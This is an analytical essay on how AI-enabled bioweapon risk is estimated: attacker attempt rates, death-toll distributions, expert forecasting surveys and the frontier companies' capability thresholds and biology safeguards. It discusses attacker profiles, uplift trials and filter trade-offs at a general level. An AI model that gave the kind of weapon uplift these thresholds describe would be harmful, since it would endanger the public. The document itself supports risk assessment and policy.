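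The trial that defines the "with AI" case would measure only one change in the first table, the rise from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates. The improvements for the other two groups are further assumptions. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, the estimate stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When only their attempt rate was raised, to one per million, the estimate stayed below 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000, so an analyst who studies ability and willingness separately could badly underestimate their combined effect.

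Righetti did not adjust any of the numbers for AI's help with planning. The people whom AI newly enables to make the virus would probably be less capable on average than those who could already make it, and so more likely to fail outside the laboratory. Righetti assumed that better plans would roughly make up for this.

### Estimating how many people would try

There is no series of comparable attacks from which to calculate an attempt rate, so Righetti looked for people who might have attempted one if they had been able to. A colleague's database of past cases contained about two STEM graduates in 30 years who seemed to meet that description, which Righetti took to imply a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year. Righetti also considered attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Americans have made at a rate of about 0.1 per million, and chose a rate for graduates between the two,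 0.03.

Righetti could only guess at the correction each comparison needed. The database probably misses some cases, but making a virus is also a very specific ambition, and Righetti assumed that these two errors cancel. Attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than assassination attempts, but Righetti treated the two as about equally frequent because records may miss a great many of both. For example, public records show roughly eight incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, or about 0.3 a year, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

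At the chosen rate of 0.03 attempts a year per million STEM graduates, 20 million graduates would make 18 attempts in 30 years, while the database suggested about two. The rate could still be right, because there were fewer graduates in the past and failed attempts often leave no trace, but nobody has observed most of the attempts in the model.

Past plots also informed the estimate of laboratory success, because people who keep trying are more likely to succeed. Righetti estimated from terrorist plots, a survey, and studies of dieting and gym membership that about half of attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, 32% would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. An AI system that helped only the most patient novices would therefore add few successful attackers.

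The 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic is the input with the least publicly available evidence. Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable known pathogen exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads to get 16%, then rounded up to 20%. The estimate draws heavily on private conversations, and Righetti withheld some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker.

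### The death toll behind the totals

Dividing the added deaths by the added chance of an epidemic gives the death toll that Righetti's headline figures imply:

$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.010 - 0.0015} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}$$

This is 14 times Walsh's 100,000. If Walsh had used it, a chatbot would have added about 17,000 expected deaths per scenario instead of 1,200.

Righetti's input for the toll was higher still, at 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. The gap arises because the "expected deaths" of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. The simulation repeatedly drew a value for each input and multiplied the values to get expected deaths a year, and Righetti reported the middle result. In a lopsided distribution, the average is well above the middle. Righetti often used lognormal distributions, which are lopsided, for inputs. A lognormal with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million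 has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million.

The difference matters to anyone weighing costs against lives, because that calculation normally uses the average. With AI, Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results are roughly lognormal, their average is about four times the median of 14,000, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. The added deaths would then be about 50,000.

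### Why a few disasters dominate the average

Suppose 99 out of 100 epidemics kill 100,000 people each and the last kills 100 million. The average is about 1.1 million, although 99 of the epidemics kill far fewer. Without the largest, the average is 100,000. In this example, Walsh's toll would be right for a typical epidemic and Righetti's implied toll would be close to the average.

The real data show a similar pattern. Righetti compared several estimates of epidemic size, based on natural outbreaks and on a survey of experts and forecasters. Most of the averages fell between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered them to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

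The average therefore depends mostly on the events for which there is the least evidence. If one epidemic in 100 is enormous, more than a third of records of 100 epidemics will include none of that size, and an analyst with such a record would underestimate the average elevenfold. The people surveyed, especially the experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the history of natural epidemics suggests. They may be right, since such a virus could be very hard to make, but there are no comparable cases to check their estimates against.

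A second scenario in Righetti's report shows how strongly the result depends on the assumed death toll. In this scenario, AI also helps identify a pathogen that a panel of specialists judges comparable to the one that caused COVID-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because Righetti raised the assumed toll per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

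### Walsh's doubts about any fixed toll

In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh gives reasons to distrust even a well-researched death toll. Walsh argues that besides the pathogen and the method of delivery, the toll depends on "unknowable human behavior", whether vaccines or antibiotics are ready, whether governments require masks, whether people wear them, and even the weather.

Some of that behaviour is a reaction to the outbreak itself. Suppose that two diseases each start with 100 infections and each patient infects two others until a response stops the spread. The milder disease kills 1% of patients and attracts so little attention that the response comes after ten rounds of infection. By then about 205,000 people have caught it, of whom about 2,000 die. The other disease kills 5% and alarms doctors enough that the response comes after seven rounds. About 25,500 people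 catch it and fewer than 1,300 die, so the disease that is five times as deadly to each patient kills fewer people.

These numbers are invented, and a severe disease could easily kill more people if the response were slow or ineffective. But the example shows why an analyst can't assume that when a chatbot helps someone choose a more dangerous agent, the death toll rises in proportion to the danger. Walsh adds that the consequences are harder to predict for an engineered strain that nobody has studied in the environment.

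Using natural epidemics partly answers this objection, because their death tolls already reflect how people reacted. A range also allows for good and bad responses. But past epidemics can't show how people would respond to a deliberate release. The attacker might strike again, for example, or investigators might identify the virus early and speed up work on a vaccine, as one of Righetti's reviewers suggested.

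### Asking experts about imaginary AI systems

A different approach is to ask specialists directly for the chance of a catastrophe, without building it up from steps. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest survey of this kind on language models and biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached each of 13 levels of ability.

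The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The table shows how the median changed under three of the conditions.

| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
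| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The experts were slightly more worried by a high AI test score than by half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. The gap is small for a sample of 46, but people also infer more from a condition than the ability it names. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. To imagine it doing so by early 2026, they had to imagine faster AI progress in general, which may have led some to raise their forecasts.

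OpenAI's model o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, so the survey, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 experts and superforecasters a similar question, before showing them the results of the laboratory trial with novices, the median was again 0.3%. The two medians aren't strictly comparable because the respondents differed. Still, forecasts about an imagined test result may be a poor guide to what people will believe once a model achieves it.

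Forecasts also varied widely around the median of 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents in the later survey put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. After learning that AI had not helped novices complete the core laboratory tasks, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

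Parry and colleagues also asked what people would conclude from a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk, which makes sense if most of the danger comes from accidents or from people who don't need a chatbot's help.

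Both surveys cover accidents and every kind of attacker, while Righetti's 0.15% covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors. Nearly all the epidemics in Righetti's model would pass the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths. If both medians were right, lone actors would cause almost half of all large human-caused epidemics. That share seems high for some of the least capable attackers, but the ranges are so wide that the two estimates don't contradict each other.

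### Does expert judgement add evidence?

Experts can add knowledge that the scenario writer lacks. Several told Righetti that anyone who could make the virus would probably also be unusually good at overcoming the practical obstacles. They had caught the mistake of multiplying unconditional probabilities, so Righetti raised the chance of success at that stage.

They can also repeat what they read in the scenario. Righetti's reviewers, six subject specialists and five superforecasters, read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers. Their medians were close to Righetti's, at 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had answered before reading the draft. Righetti acknowledges that the draft gave reviewers more information but could also anchor them to its numbers.

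The larger survey avoided that problem, since its respondents did not see Righetti's estimates. But the survey is not independent of the model either. Righetti co-authored the survey, drew on its answers when choosing several of the model's inputs, and recruited the five superforecasters from its participants. Righetti says that the survey's results on the size of epidemics should count more as validation than as independent evidence, because of information the respondents had been given. Treating the model, the review and the survey as three separate confirmations would count some of the same judgements more than once.

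Some of the experts' judgements can be checked. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists, which suggests that they underestimated it. But they overestimated its effect in the laboratory trial, where it made no clear difference. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it, when the true rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Because the experts erred in both directions, an analyst can't correct for the errors by shifting every answer in the same direction.

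Accuracy in predicting the laboratory trial is also weak evidence of accuracy on the final question. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median risk of 0.18% before they saw the results, close to the whole group's 0.3%. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of an epidemic in 2028, and even a year without one would barely help distinguish a forecast of 0.005% from one of 1%.

An earlier tournament points to the same limit. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters and biorisk experts agreed most closely on catastrophes from natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%. For that question, they had a historical record to consult. On the other questions, the superforecasters generally gave lower risks than the experts.

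### What a wide range can still tell an official

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends using forecasts from a tournament of this kind because they are probably the best estimates available, though it accepts that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially. The forecasters had good records, talked to specialists and had incentives to do well. These are reasonable grounds for preferring their numbers to one analyst's guess, but the numbers could still be poor estimates.

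The stronger defence is that the disagreement is useful. In Righetti's review, the typical 90% range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. An official can see from these ranges that counting graduates more carefully would help little, and that evidence on who wants to attack would help much more. Righetti suggests that government agencies may already have some of that evidence.

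An estimate can settle some decisions even if its range is wide. Righetti values the added deaths in the case with AI at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Anywhere in that range, a safeguard that removed most of the risk would be worth buying at $1 billion a year but not at $5 trillion. People would need to argue about the inputs only if the cost fell somewhere in between.

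This works only if the true value lies inside the range, and people seem to have set their ranges too narrowly. For several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one range in each such pair must have missed the true value. Averaging can hide these disagreements. The six specialists' median for the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median comes from a separate set of answers, so any one specialist may not have held both views. One reviewer wrote of the multiplication, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

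In the later survey, the forecasts moved much closer together after respondents had seen both the trial results and one another's answers. The narrower range reflects new evidence about the risk if the trial persuaded them, but not if they simply moved towards the group. Parry and colleagues showed respondents the results and the answers at the same time, so the survey can't separate the two effects. A future survey could reveal the trial results first and ask for new forecasts before revealing the other answers.

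## How scenarios enter company thresholds and safeguards

AI companies rarely estimate expected deaths before they release a model. They usually check whether the model has reached a capability threshold that would call for added safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a limit on risk itself would be more direct, but that the likelihood and severity of an attack are too uncertain for companies to apply one reliably.

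A threshold for biological weapons is a notional scenario reduced to a sentence or two. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for instance, covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold specifies an actor, a weapon and a baseline, and it implies the same comparison as Walsh's paired scenarios. It leaves out the attacker's money and time, the steps of the attack, the number of attempts and the death toll.

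### What the current thresholds specify

The table below compares three companies' thresholds. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which Anterola and colleagues were still using in July 2026.

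| Threshold | Actor | Weapon | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known chemical or biological | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Novel chemical or biological | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
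| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known chemical or biological | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or a model working without people | Highly dangerous and novel; for a model working alone, also regulated agents | None stated | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | No generative AI | "Severe scale" |
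| Google DeepMind, tracked level | The same | The same | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |

The difference in baselines alone could lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model no better than the best chatbots of 2023 might still show uplift over OpenAI's 2021 tools, but by definition it would show none over Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons. A baseline fixed to one year keeps gradual improvement visible, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may become too rigid over time.

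When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it can use a second baseline: what other public models offer. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release while the total risk grows.

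Some thresholds have also become less specific. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise, and compared the model with the online resources of 2023. The current version has no budget, time limit or baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold used to refer to a "mass casualty event" and now refers to uplift in "reference scenarios". The company says it has developed specific scenarios for each type of risk, but it doesn't describe them in the threshold or the section around it. Readers can't tell whether a model has to provide uplift in one of these scenarios or all of them.

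Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The wording also matters legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation. A company would find it easier to dispute a breach of "severe scale" than a breach of "more than 1,000 deaths".

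### From showing danger to failing to rule it out

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release a model with weaker safeguards. The company argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

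The new rule made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, plus or minus 13 points, while those with only the internet scored 25%. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times as high, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the level that would call for stricter safeguards. Everyone who used the model also made critical mistakes.

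Based on its average score, Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold. But if the 13 points are a margin of error, its ratio could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, a range that includes the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, the same calculation gives a range from 1.2 to 2.1. Anthropic also looked at several other tests, and its decisions were consistent with these ranges. It gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, and kept Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones.

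OpenAI likewise took the precaution of treating GPT-5 as High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. In 2026, the company applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks, announcing that it could not rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic was still significantly uncertain how much risk Opus 4 posed. It didn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous work. Anthropic now gives the stricter safeguards to any model whose general capabilities, as judged by automated tests, are similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It saves its expensive human trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. Anthropic can therefore extend a precautionary classification to new models without anyone learning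 whether the first model needed it.

### How much precaution is enough?

The case for precaution is that waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI as calling it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether one happens before choosing safeguards. The argument doesn't require that a model has probably crossed the threshold. Safeguards are worth having if

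$$q \times L > C$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model has crossed, $L$ is the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and $C$ is their cost. If safeguards would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $500 million, for example, a company should add them whenever $q$ is above 5%.

Someone can always write a scenario that the evidence does not rule out. If an eight-week trial finds no effect on undergraduates, the next scenario can feature a graduate student or give the attacker a year. A writer can also make $L$ large enough to justify almost any cost.

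Even a fixed scenario is hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one novice in 1,000 could succeed with a model's help, researchers would need about 3,000 novices to try and every one of them to fail:

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

At the cost per person of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, this would take about $37 million.

This is a good reason for companies to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough, but it doesn't justify abandoning precaution. Anthropic ruled out the need for stricter safeguards on Sonnet 4, so its standard can be met, but meeting it gets harder as models improve. Anthropic released the later Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Opus 5.

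### When the wording misses the risk

A company can apply its threshold carefully and still measure the wrong thing. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic acknowledged that the wording of its threshold, read literally, did not match the risk the company had in mind.

The threshold for novel weapons then covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The "significantly help" criterion is loose for experts, who can get significant help from a good literature search, but the criterion for damage is very demanding.

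Anthropic rewrote this threshold on May 26, 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). A model now has to provide more help to meet it. It must be able to replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The minimum harm is lower than before, and is now comparable to that of COVID-19.

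ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company terms, reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification. That seems to understate the change, because a model can greatly speed up an expert team without replacing a world-leading specialist, so the same model could be classified differently under the new wording. The new wording is easier to connect to a test and may well describe the danger better.

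Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released after the change, is a possible example. In its system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, the judgment would have depended mainly on how damaging a weapon those actors could make. Anthropic called its conclusion much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

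The threshold for known weapons hasn't become much easier to judge either. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed it. But *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, quotes the company as finding it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons.

Anthropic has dealt with uncertainty differently at its two thresholds. It treats a model as over the threshold for known weapons when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it, but it has concluded that models are under the threshold for novel weapons while admitting considerable doubt. An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in the evidence bias such findings towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels that would make companies act earlier.

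The bias is a concern because in February 2026 Anthropic had not worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons. Without that detail, high test scores are hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on creative biology questions on which people with PhDs scored 0.14, but Anthropic called the result a weak signal because it was unclear how the score related to the threshold. The bias did less harm than it might have, because Anthropic added safeguards against novel weapons without concluding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

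### From novices to research scientists

A change in the imagined attacker affects ordinary users through those added safeguards. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Opus 4 mainly in response to a scenario in which people with modest resources and little expertise make a known weapon. It assumed that these people would need detailed guidance over weeks or months, so it focused on preventing sustained help. For novel weapons, the only current measure in the summary of its February 2026 report was to keep monitoring what models could do.

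Expert attackers call for different safeguards because a trained scientist may need only occasional help, and the questions can look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for blocking much more. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a capable model could speed up. A month later, Anthropic published cases of working scientists whose use of Claude had raised concern.

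Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. An automated classifier spots these questions and sends them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists could still use Opus 5, but they lost whatever Fable 5 did better, which could be the reason someone developing a treatment would choose it.

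A broad filter will mostly stop innocent people because attackers are so rare. If one biology question in a million came from someone planning an attack, and the filter blocked 1% of legitimate questions, it would block about 10,000 legitimate questions for each malicious one asked. Cutting false alarms by 85% would reduce this to 1,500, which is much better for users but still a large number. Whether blocking that many legitimate questions is worthwhile depends on how often people attempt attacks and how much harm an attack would cause, and neither company tests nor most thresholds provide these figures.

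Letting verified biologists use a less restricted model would reduce how much the filters hinder legitimate work. Anthropic has introduced a verification programme for life scientists, and as early as February 2026 it allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters. Checking credentials should work fairly well against the novice in the older scenario, who has none, but less well against the expert in the newer one, who may have a doctorate, a laboratory and a respectable employer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption, but said that its checks would have to improve as it granted more exemptions.

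### Making scenario-based claims checkable

Gupta and colleagues propose that evaluators fix the type of attacker, the baseline, the scope of the attack and the decision rule before a study begins. Zhang made a similar proposal for the actor profile. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the model sometimes gave expert-level instruction in all four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but it materially improved people's plans only in the radiological one. If a company could choose its decision rule after seeing such results, it could report concern in all four areas or only in the radiological one.

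Anthropic gave up tests fixed in advance on the grounds that the best tests keep changing. That reason applies more to the questions in a test than to the scenario behind it. A company could replace every question each year and still keep the same attacker, with the same education, budget and deadline. If it later decided the attacker was unrealistic, it could report results for both the old and new profiles.

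Companies could also report how their conclusions change under rival assumptions. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking their harm calculations this way, by varying whether AI affects the chance of success or the damage. Companies could test their decision rules in the same way. In the Opus 4 trial, the average fell below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the upper end of the range exceeded it. Judged only by the size of the rise, Opus 4 (38 points) and Sonnet 4 (17 points) would both have met the ten-point requirement that Gupta and colleagues used. Reporting all these results would let readers see how much the verdict depended on the rule.

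Anthropic already does some of this in prose. Its February report considers what would follow if, contrary to the report's main assumption, a novice could get enough help from a single short session. The report concludes that Anthropic's safeguards would still reduce the risk but that the company would be less confident in them, though it doesn't estimate how much less.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish what would change their conclusions, by pairing each measurable sign of danger with a required level of protection. They also ask for change logs that give reasons, because they found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic publishes a change log. It has also listed developments that would make it reconsider its safeguards, such as a change in the number of potential attackers or in how long they would need a model, but it has not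 said how large the change would have to be.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. The update could correct a badly set threshold or dismiss a valid warning. Outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change to tell which.

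Secrecy limits how much of this companies can do. In its February report, Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get help from its models but redacts one of them. It also redacts a whole section on safeguards, citing public safety. Without the missing material, readers can't fully check the report's conclusion that the risk from known weapons is "very low but not negligible". Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose each redaction and to aim to give a brief reason.

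Much of what a reader needs is harmless to publish, though. Gupta and colleagues published their recruits' level of education, the baseline, the minimum number of casualties and the decision rule, none of which would help someone carry out an attack. Google DeepMind could describe the actors and baselines in its reference scenarios in the same way.

When parts of a report have to stay secret, outside reviewers can read the full text and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic requires such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research, so it would not require one for a model that crossed only a biological threshold. The trust that elects most of the company's board can also request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.
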